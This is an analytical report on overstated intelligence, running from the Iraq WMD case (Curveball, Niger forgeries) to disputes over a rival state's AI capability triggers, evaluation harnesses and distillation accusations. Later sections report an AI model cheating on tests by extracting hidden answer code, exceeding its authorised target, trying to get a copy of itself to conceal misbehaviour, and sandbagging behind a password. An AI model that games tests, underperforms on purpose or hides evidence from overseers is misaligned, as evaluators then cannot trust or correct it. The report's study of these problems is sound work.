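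In December 2002 CIA officials met to argue over Curveball. An operations officer said that nobody should rely on him, and a biological weapons analyst defended him. The memo written after the meeting gave several reasons to believe him, including that American contractors had reproduced his design and "it works". The arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg later looked into this claim and concluded that nobody had built a working copy and that apparently only drawings existed, according to *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006).

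On 5 February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the American case to the Security Council. He described "biological weapons factories on wheels" and cited Curveball's account as eyewitness testimony. The CIA division chief says he had warned the agency's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and raised the problem again with its director, George Tenet, the night before the speech. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that neither man recalled such a warning. The commission was confident that some doubts had reached McLaughlin, but found no evidence that anyone passed them to Powell, who had spent days trying to remove weak material from his speech.

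Curveball made up the claim about mobile factories, but Powell probably believed it when he repeated it. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, after travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. He told the *Guardian* in 2011 that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger. One contained the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador with contacts in Niger, to investigate. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract. But he recalled that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean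 uranium.

US intelligence agencies wrote in the National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to obtain uranium, but left this out of their key judgements. The State Department's intelligence bureau called the claims that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa highly dubious. Only the Energy Department relied on these claims to any significant degree, and the CIA persuaded the White House to remove a similar claim from the president's speech of 7 October 2002.

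Two days after that speech, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of documents about the alleged sale. INR soon warned other agencies that it doubted the documents were genuine. The CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for several months. Meanwhile, the CIA kept answering officials' questions about the alleged sale, including one from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, without mentioning INR's doubts.

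On 28 January 2003 Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently tried to obtain "significant quantities of uranium from Africa". Nobody in the intelligence agencies had asked him to remove the line. Attributing the claim to Britain allowed him to use it even though his own agencies had thought it too weak for their key judgements.

The United States gave the documents to the IAEA the following month. The agency's experts compared them with genuine letters from the government of Niger and found forged signatures, misspelled words and wrong titles for officials. One document cited an outdated law and described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that date fell on a Friday. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were "not authentic" (IAEA, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*).

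Four days later, the CIA wrote in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) that it did not dispute this, and that the United States had expressed concern about the documents when it handed them over. American officials had thus told the inspectors about their doubts shortly after the president made the claim publicly without expressing any. The CIA withdrew its three original reports in April, after the war had begun.

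A claim can be true even if a document supporting it is forged. In Britain, Lord Butler's official review of 2004 judged the government's statement about African uranium "well-founded" because it rested on other intelligence about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999. British officials had not seen the forged papers when they published the claim in September 2002. But the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It did find a record of a Ugandan businessman's 2001 offer of uranium, which Iraq appears to have turned down.

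### The public paper and Powell's speech

The White House asked in May 2002 for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons. The agencies started writing it before Congress requested the classified National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) in September. Officials later tried to make the two texts agree, and in doing so dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the public paper. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* gives an example. In the NIE, the agencies wrote, "We judge that all key aspects" of the biological programme "are active", but in the public paper the sentence began with "All key aspects".

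The officials also cut an admission from the passage on chemical weapons (CW). According to an article reposted by the Global Policy Forum, the classified text included the words "we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile", and the public text did not. The Senate committee concluded that these cuts "misrepresented their judgments to the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

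| Evidence | Classified NIE, October 2002 | Public paper, October 2002 | Powell, 5 February 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies think they are for centrifuges. The Energy Department and INR dissent by name. | Most specialists think they are for centrifuges. "Some" disagree, but the paper does not name them. | Admits that experts disagree, then argues for centrifuges. |
| Mobile laboratories | Attributed to several sources, with no warning about Curveball. | Presented as fact. | Presented as fact on the word of an eyewitness and other sources. |
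| Uranium from Africa | In the text but not the key judgements. INR dissents. | Left out. | Left out. |

Powell told the Council that "solid sources" supported every statement he made. He was more open about the tubes than the public paper was, since he described the rocket explanation and said that Iraq and other experts supported it. But he did not say that these experts included the Energy Department's, whose dissent carried special weight because they knew centrifuges. His claim about the laboratories was much further from the evidence, because he had not heard the warnings.

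These omissions mattered because few people could compare the versions. Congress authorised the use of force a week after the public paper appeared. Its members could read the classified NIE, but the public and most foreign governments could not. Only a small group could have discovered how much depended on Curveball.

### What the inspectors found

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. Inspections resumed on 27 November. The IAEA covered nuclear weapons, and UNMOVIC, a UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

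By 7 March the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 that it had never inspected before. In one three-week period its staff surveyed about 2,000 kilometres by vehicle for radiation. They also took air and water samples, interviewed scientists and checked buildings that satellites had shown to be new or rebuilt. To test the claim about the tubes, a team of centrifuge specialists studied Iraqi design papers, purchase records and committee minutes. They learned that Iraqi engineers had set the specifications by measuring a few imported rockets, and that a series of committees had later changed them. This explained the oddly strict tolerances that had impressed the CIA.

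ElBaradei concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq would have struggled to adapt them. Questions about magnets remained open, but none of the magnets Iraq had declared could be used directly in a centrifuge bearing. Overall, his inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme".

UNMOVIC later counted 731 inspections at 411 sites in all. It found some empty chemical warheads and ruled that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range. Iraq began destroying those missiles in March under UNMOVIC's supervision. Blix told the Council on 7 March that his teams had looked for mobile weapons factories and found food-testing laboratories and seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of banned activity. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2005 that UN inspectors had searched Curveball's former workplace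 on 8 February, three days after Powell's speech, and that the site's layout did not match his story.

In January 2003, Blix said that inspectors had entered every site they wanted to see, promptly in all but one case, but that Iraq had not explained what had happened to all of its old weapons (UN News, *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'*, 2003). By March he had seen more initiatives from Iraq, but according to the Iraq Inquiry, the British inquiry chaired by Sir John Chilcot, he did not regard them as the "immediate" cooperation the Security Council had demanded. He thought the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March, and the war began the next day (Blix, *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, 2003).

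### Why the findings did not stop the war

Resolution 1441 required Iraq to cooperate fully and account for its weapons. Finding no weapons did not show that Iraq had done either, so Washington could argue that Iraq was in breach even if inspectors never found a bomb. The United States also had a large army waiting in the region and did not accept that the inspectors were right. On 16 March Cheney said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam Hussein was doing.

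History partly supported Cheney. Before the Gulf War, American intelligence agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war, they were shocked to discover how many methods of enriching uranium Iraq had been pursuing. Iraq then hid records and equipment from inspectors for years. It admitted making biological weapons only in 1995, after inspectors confronted it with evidence and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected.

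Iraq had also destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, so it could not later prove that they were gone. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam Hussein wanted to escape sanctions but also to look strong to his enemies, so he gave up the weapons but kept creating confusion about whether he still had them. The analysts did not seriously consider this possibility.

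Analysts had reason to suspect Saddam Hussein, but the commission found that over time they began to demand proof that Iraq did not have weapons. They dismissed Iraq's true statement that the tubes were for rockets as a "cover story". In one CIA memorandum about the mobile factories, the author wrote that "years of fruitless searches" by earlier UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden", which meant that even a search that found nothing could not count in Iraq's favour.

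Past concealment does make an empty search less reassuring, but it cannot make one incriminating. Suppose an analyst is initially 90 per cent sure that a country has hidden weapons, which means odds of 9 to 1. If the weapons exist, each round of inspections has a 30 per cent chance of finding some and a 70 per cent chance of finding nothing. If they do not exist, inspectors will find nothing every time. Each empty round therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7:

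odds after *n* empty rounds = 9 × 0.7ⁿ

After five rounds, the probability is about 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and after ten it is about 20 per cent. These figures are invented and assume that each round has an independent chance of finding something. If a single hiding method could defeat every round, ten rounds would be little more informative than one, and the analyst might reasonably stay about 86 per cent sure. But the probability should never rise above the original 90 per cent merely because inspectors found nothing.

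In his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix said of weapons missing from Iraq's accounts that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but he did not rule out that they did. The American agencies could have lowered their confidence in this way when the inspectors reported, but the CIA kept its view of the tubes until the war and, according to the commission, had still not published a reassessment in March 2005.

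### The dispute over politicization

Politicization of intelligence can affect what analysts conclude, how officials use those conclusions in public, or both. The early American inquiries looked mainly at the analysts. The Senate committee reported in July 2004 that it had found no evidence of officials pressing analysts to change their judgements on Iraq's weapons. But it also found that the analysts' main conclusions "either overstated or were not supported by" the underlying reports, as quoted in PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). Levi (2004) noted in *Technical Difficulties* that the committee left the question of whether the administration had exaggerated to a later report.

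The Silberman-Robb Commission agreed that nobody had changed a judgement under pressure, though its mandate did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence. Every analyst it asked denied altering a conclusion for political reasons, and the CIA's ombudsman had heard the same in confidential interviews. These denials are limited evidence, since people may not notice that they are adjusting their views to suit their superiors. The commission also had a 2004 survey in which 17 per cent of analysts in the CIA's weapons analysis centre said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23 per cent in the agency's analytical branch as a whole. That does not suggest unusual pressure on the weapons analysts, but the survey was taken when the war was already a year old.

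The British inquiries reached similar conclusions about their own government. Butler found no deliberate distortion, but thought the government's September 2002 dossier had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence. Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. But it concluded that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options.

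Paul Pillar, then the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, rejects this test as too narrow. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. In his view the pressure was subtle, because analysts knew which conclusions their superiors would welcome and officials kept asking for material that would support a war. The commission quotes the officer in his post describing a "zeitgeist" in which analysts thought war inevitable. But the officer also said he did not see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion about Iraq's weapons from the intelligence they had.

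The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders are most likely to politicize intelligence when they have publicly committed to a policy and face strong opposition at home, because they then need the agencies' authority to win people over. The timing of the 2002 estimate fits this. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the shift from earlier assessments to that estimate "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers' views had begun to influence the agencies. John Prados of the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, goes further and argues that the analysis followed the publicity. He notes that a draft of the public paper existed in July 2002, before anyone had requested the estimate it was supposed to summarize.

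Robert Jervis, another political scientist, put more weight on ordinary mistakes. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that hidden weapons were the most plausible explanation of Iraq's behaviour, and that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have reversed their conclusion. He also noted that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war believed much the same thing. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the commission found that Western services had shared reports without always revealing their sources, so several of them could unknowingly have been relying on one man.

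The evidence on the tubes supports Jervis's account of how the error began. The CIA formed its view in 2001, before the campaign for war, and misread technical facts that it could have checked. Pressure is a better explanation for the Energy Department's odd position in 2002. The department's analyst denied that there had been any pressure, but also told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. The commission did not treat this as politicization, but the analyst's statement comes close to Pillar's description of analysts who sense what is wanted without receiving an order.

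Curveball's reports began under President Clinton, and the agencies were citing them as credible by December 2000, so a wish to invade Iraq cannot explain why analysts first believed him, though it may help explain why officials did so little with the warnings. On the day before Powell's speech, the American official who had met Curveball repeated his concerns by email. According to the Senate committee's 2004 report, a CIA colleague replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, and that those in power were probably not very interested in whether he knew what he was talking about. Analysts told the commission that managers were slow to disown him after the invasion, partly because of how it would look to the agency's leaders and the White House.

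The Niger claim is the clearest case of officials choosing which intelligence to use. Most analysts gave it little weight and the CIA had already kept it out of one speech, yet the president used it in his most important address of the year. Carelessness also played a part, since the CIA had never examined the documents and did not object to the line. The Senate committee addressed officials' public statements in June 2008, over the objections of most of its Republican members. It found that the intelligence estimates generally supported officials' claims about a nuclear programme, but that officials had not conveyed the substantial disagreements among the agencies. It was more critical of their statements that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, which the intelligence did not support. Officials made that claim even though analysts had resisted the administration's view.

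## How evidence about a rival's AI can be overstated

The evidence that a rival's AI has crossed a capability trigger will often be a test score. Unlike measurements of Iraq's disputed aluminium tubes, the score depends on the testers' choices as well as on what is being tested. Testers decide which tools the model gets, how much computing it may use, how many attempts it has and what counts as success. Different choices, all made in good faith, can produce very different scores for the same model, so an accuser can exaggerate the model's capability without forging anything, by citing only the most alarming score.

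### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success.

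A model's time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A note on the method's limits from METR (2026) puts horizons 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. An accuser who quotes a software horizon as if it covered all mental work is therefore exaggerating.

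In June 2026, METR published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated often (METR, 2026). METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness (the software that manages a model's tools, memory and attempts during a test). Sol's time horizon depended on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

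| How METR treated cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates are so far apart because the long tasks largely determine a strong model's horizon, and METR has few of them. When it left out the runs in which Sol cheated, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It thought Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research, judging from other test results and the long-term trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos.

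If a treaty had set a trigger at 40 hours, an accuser could have truthfully said that METR had obtained an estimate of over 270 hours, and OpenAI could have truthfully replied that METR's usual method gave 11.3 hours. Neither figure could have settled whether the trigger had been crossed, because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Cheating is still evidence of some ability. A model that extracts hidden code may be good at breaking into computers, which would matter if the trigger concerned hacking. But it has not shown that it can complete the long software project the task required.

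Even without much cheating, the margin of error is wide. METR's January note estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR researcher who wrote it had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. An accuser could quote only the top of such a range and claim the model "may already" have a 20-hour horizon.

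### Two harnesses for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a route to it. The score reflects how many moves a model needs compared with human players. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

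| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long histories. The two best-known scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings, but the harnesses' scores still differ by 36 points when both run at maximum effort.

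OpenAI had explained the cause in July, when Sol did badly on the same games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed the same pattern.

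ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, which makes it a good choice for a ranking. But a capability trigger concerns what a model can do for its owner, and a defence ministry is unlikely to run its best model with a poor memory. The higher score may therefore be the fairer one for judging whether a model has crossed a trigger.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is harder to defend. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made this comparison without a caveat. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large rise. An accuser who made the same mistake about a rival could make real progress look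 like an impossible leap.

An accuser could also exaggerate what the score means. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. A high score is not direct evidence that a model can attack an electricity network.

Other tests also depend on the harness. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three harnesses on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between harnesses when Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault, and by 14 points when Starace counted those runs as wrong answers. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points. One harness also had different tools, which may explain part of the difference. This is a small study by one researcher, but it shows that no single correction for the harness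 works for every model.

### One model on both sides of a 40-hour line

Suppose a treaty sets a trigger at a 50 per cent time horizon of 40 hours, and inspectors test Kestrel, an invented model from Country B. They choose tasks that take people 20, 40 or 80 hours and run Kestrel 100 times at each length with a standard harness. They then repeat the test with the harness Kestrel's developers use.

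| Task length | Honest successes, standard harness | Cheated | Failed | Honest successes, developers' harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 60 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| 40 hours | 42 | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| 80 hours | 24 | 28 | 48 | 42 |

METR fits a curve to all its data, but a simpler method will do here. Find the two neighbouring lengths between which the success rate drops past 50 per cent. If *L* is the shorter length, *a* the success rate there and *b* the rate at twice that length, then:

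horizon = *L* × 2^((*a* − 50) / (*a* − *b*))

An analyst who counts cheating as failure uses success rates of 60 and 42 per cent and gets 20 × 2^(10/18), or about 29 hours, which puts Kestrel below the threshold.

A colleague leaves out the runs in which Kestrel cheated, because nobody knows whether it would have succeeded without cheating. That leaves 42 successes in 80 runs at 40 hours, or 52.5 per cent, and 24 in 72 at 80 hours, or 33.3 per cent. The horizon is now about 44 hours, which puts Kestrel above the trigger.

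An analyst may prefer the developers' harness because Country B would use it in practice. With that harness, the analyst can count all cheating as failure and still get a higher figure. The success rate falls from 58 per cent at 40 hours to 42 per cent at 80 hours, which gives a horizon of about 57 hours.

Country A's minister can announce that "inspectors measured a horizon of 57 hours" and Country B's can announce 29, without either having lied or miscalculated. The parties could prevent much of this dispute by agreeing on the harness, the computing budget and the rule on cheating before anyone has a result to defend.

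With 80 runs, a success rate of 52.5 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, even if every run is independent. The true rate at 40 hours could therefore easily be below 50 per cent, and anyone reporting the 44-hour result honestly would say it is too close to judge.

### Budgets, repeated attempts and artificial conditions

A larger computing budget can also raise a score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested this for the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Budgets are usually set in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Published tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, typically allow about 64,000 tokens per attempt, and the researchers allowed 5 million. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million. Larger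 budgets substantially improved scores on both, and on cybersecurity tests.

An accuser who reports a model's score without the cost of achieving it can make an expensive ability look cheap and widely available. A score that took a very large budget is good evidence of what a rich state could do with the model, but poor evidence of what a small criminal group could do.

In some of the runs, McFadyen and colleagues also told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again, up to 999 times. A score achieved with this help could exaggerate how useful the model would be in research, where there is usually nobody to confirm an answer immediately. The help is more realistic for hacking, since a hacker who gets into a server may find out at once that the attempt worked.

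Testers can also report the best of several attempts. On one test of reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates, Astra scored 99.2 per cent "within four attempts", as the software developer Simon Willison reported. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in four = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴

A model with a 70 per cent chance of solving each problem on a single attempt would score 99.2 per cent when allowed four. Astra's true single-attempt rate may be higher than 70 per cent, because it probably solves some problems every time. But an accuser who leaves out the words "within four attempts" could make a 70 per cent success rate look like near certainty.

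The same problem could affect the electricity trigger, which requires three successes in ten attempts. If Heron succeeds in only 10 per cent of attempts, it has about a 7 per cent chance of passing a single test. If Country A runs the whole test 20 times, Heron has a 77 per cent chance of passing at least once. If it passes, Country A can publish a genuine log of that test.

Switching off safeguards can also change a result. OpenAI reported in September that, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time. An accuser would exaggerate by presenting that figure as the behaviour of the product available to the public, which has safeguards. The figure also measures what Sol tended to do, not the most it could do. Testing without safeguards is still often reasonable for a capability trigger, because a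 government that controls a model can remove them.

A model may also score well because it has seen the answers. The answers to the GAIA questions that Starace used are public, so they could have been in a model's training data, and the models could search the web during the test. An accuser might present a memorised answer as proof of a general skill. Faulty questions can instead lower scores. METR's January note points out that if even 2 per cent of tasks were faulty, every model might appear unable to reach 99 per cent reliability.

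Success in a simulation may not carry over to the real world. The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that McFadyen and colleagues included in their study, has 32 steps, and a model earns partial credit for each one. A model that completes 24 steps fails to reach the final objective but still scores 75 per cent, which a minister could describe as "75 per cent of a successful cyberattack". METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they come with clear instructions and a computer can mark the result. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole of the work instead of relying on automatic marking.

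### Why a low score does not clear the accused

Most of these choices can also make a model look weaker than it is. Elicitation means the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Starace cites earlier research in which better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a software test from 33 to 62 per cent. If a trigger had been set at 50 per cent, testers who stopped at 33 might have reported that the model was safely below it.

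Weak elicitation can be hard to spot. Researchers may describe their prompts fully and still have chosen poor ones, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI tests. The problem may persist as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that tests with a fixed budget can increasingly understate the abilities of newer models, which make better use of large budgets. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness, but the results did not support this.

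A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) raises the possibility that bad actors will train models to defeat tests for dangerous abilities. Country B could, for example, train Heron to fail the network exercise unless the user types a secret password. Inspectors could try to recover the ability with further training, but Harack and colleagues think this might not work if the password hides the ability so well that no trace remains to build on. A model might also underperform without its developer intending it. METR found that Sol reasoned a lot about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Neither observation shows that Sol deliberately scored low, but both make it harder to assume that a model always tries its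 best.

Harack and colleagues point out that it is harder for a state to prove that it lacks an AI ability than to prove that it has one, which it can do by demonstration. A failed test should still count as evidence that the state lacks the ability. Suppose a third country thinks it equally likely that Heron has or has not crossed the trigger. Suppose also that a model below the trigger would fail the inspectors' test 95 per cent of the time, while a model above it would fail 40 per cent of the time because of weak elicitation or sandbagging. A failure would then multiply the odds that Heron has crossed by 0.40/0.95, lowering the probability from 50 to about 30 per cent. If better elicitation meant that a model above the trigger failed only 10 per cent of the time, the probability would fall to about 10 per cent.

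These figures are invented, but the direction of the result does not depend on them. If Country A treats a low score as proof that Country B is hiding something, it repeats the CIA's reasoning about "years of fruitless searches" in Iraq. Country A should have separate evidence to claim sandbagging, such as a training record or a version of the model that scores much higher.

### Open-weight and unreleased models

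Anyone with suitable computers can test an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. METR has measured several Chinese ones, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and government testers have also examined Chinese models. If Country A makes a false claim about an open-weight model, laboratories in other countries can repeat the test with a different harness or a larger budget. METR says its evaluations typically take at least one or two weeks. The cost is small for a government. ARC Prize's most expensive September run with Astra, which is not an open-weight model, cost about $50,000.

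Publishing one model does not reveal what else a developer has. Even two versions with the same name can have different abilities. Anthropic gave the UK institute two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

Outsiders can also test a model that a company offers only as an online service, but they need the company's help to go much further. For its evaluation of Sol, METR received a version without some of the usual restrictions and could read the model's private reasoning. In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. A defence ministry probably would not give a rival even this much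 access, so an accuser usually has to judge an unreleased military model from indirect evidence.

### Chips, power and satellite pictures

Governments can follow shipments of advanced chips through customs records and look for large purchases in financial data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes both among the methods a state can use without its rival's permission. A sudden rise in imports may reveal a data centre that the rival has not declared. But a country can make its own chips, use older ones or buy through shell companies, and a purchase record does not show what the buyer did with the chips.

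Estimates of the computing used to train a model can be far too high when analysts have to guess several quantities and multiply them. Suppose Country A thinks that Country B has between 10,000 and 20,000 chips, and that between half and all of them were used to train one model, at between 25 and 50 per cent of capacity, for between 60 and 120 days. The highest value in each range is twice the lowest, so the top estimate of total computing is 16 times the bottom one. A minister who quotes only the top estimate is relying on four high guesses at once, much as the missile forecasters did. Even a correct figure would only suggest what the model might be able to do.

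Satellite images can show large buildings and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show heat from chips. Electricity use can give a rough estimate of how much computing a site does. Wasil and colleagues think such estimates may only be good enough to detect large violations, and a state could hide a data centre underground or disguise its power use by building it inside a power station. Photographs also cannot show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, because the same chips can do both.

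Information about chips can also help an innocent state. If inspectors can account for nearly all of Country B's known chips, few are left for a secret project. Harack and colleagues caution that a state could make more in secret, but money and skilled workers limit how many. This evidence can limit how much Country B could plausibly be hiding, though a small hidden site might still be enough to run an existing model.

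### Documents and insiders

An intercepted document can describe the model itself, which a satellite picture cannot. A training log might show when Heron passed a test, what tools it used and how often it failed. A presentation to a minister is much weaker evidence, because the people who wrote it may be describing a target, seeking more funding or choosing the best result. OpenAI publicly chose the best result when it introduced Astra with the 99.9 per cent score on ARC-AGI-3. If spies found a similar claim in a Country B memo, they would need to know the harness and budget used in the test before comparing the score with a trigger.

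An accuser can change the meaning of messages without altering a word by publishing only some of them. Suppose one engineer writes, "It got all the way to the control server", and another replies, "Only because we gave it the password." If the accuser publishes only the first message, it will falsely suggest that the AI gained access without help, even though the message is genuine. Outsiders cannot tell whether the accuser is withholding the rest to protect a source or to hide the second message.

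Insiders can explain what is missing from documents, and may know about projects that produce no visible signs. Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and paying for verified information. They cite the American financial regulator's programme, under which whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported misconduct at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. Rewards on that scale could also attract fabricators like Curveball.

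A sincere insider may know only some of the facts. An engineer who watched Heron succeed once may not have seen the 40 runs in which it failed, and another may only have heard about the success from a colleague. Interviews that Country B arranges are not much more reliable, because it can keep away anyone who saw a violation and offer only people it trusts. An insider's account is much more useful if it comes with the complete test records, including the failed runs, because outside experts can then check whether the result meets the trigger's terms.

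## US allegations against Chinese AI developers

In 2026 American companies and officials accused several Chinese developers of copying American AI models and using advanced chips that the United States restricts. These cases show how a state makes claims about a rival's AI, how outsiders respond, and how penalties can follow while the facts are still disputed. They do not concern a capability trigger, and a developer's denial does not prove that an accusation is false.

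### Anthropic's disclosure in February

Most of the accusations concern distillation. A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. It may also ask the stronger model to write out its reasoning step by step, or to grade the weaker model's attempts so that training can reward the better ones. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the Chinese developers allegedly distilled their competitors' models, in breach of the terms of use.

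On 23 February, Anthropic accused three developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the number of exchanges for each developer and describes the evidence against it.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | How Anthropic made the link |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Accounts shared payment methods and acted in step. Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers. |
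| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data and infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing matched its public product plans. |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths. A reader who saw only the total and the three names could easily have overestimated DeepSeek's share.

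Like the charge against Heron, a charge of distillation combines several claims: that someone queried the model on a large scale, that a particular company was responsible, that the company trained its own model on the answers, and that this training explains why its model is good. Anthropic was well placed to know about the queries and who sent them, but it could not observe the training, which took place on other companies' computers. A count of exchanges cannot by itself show that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but Anthropic wrote that it does, and concluded that the case for export controls was stronger than ever.

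Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution and that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their systems. It shared technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It published a reworded example of a typical prompt, but no logs or account records. In *Fortune*, Lichtenberg (2026) described the accusation as an unexpected turn in a long debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

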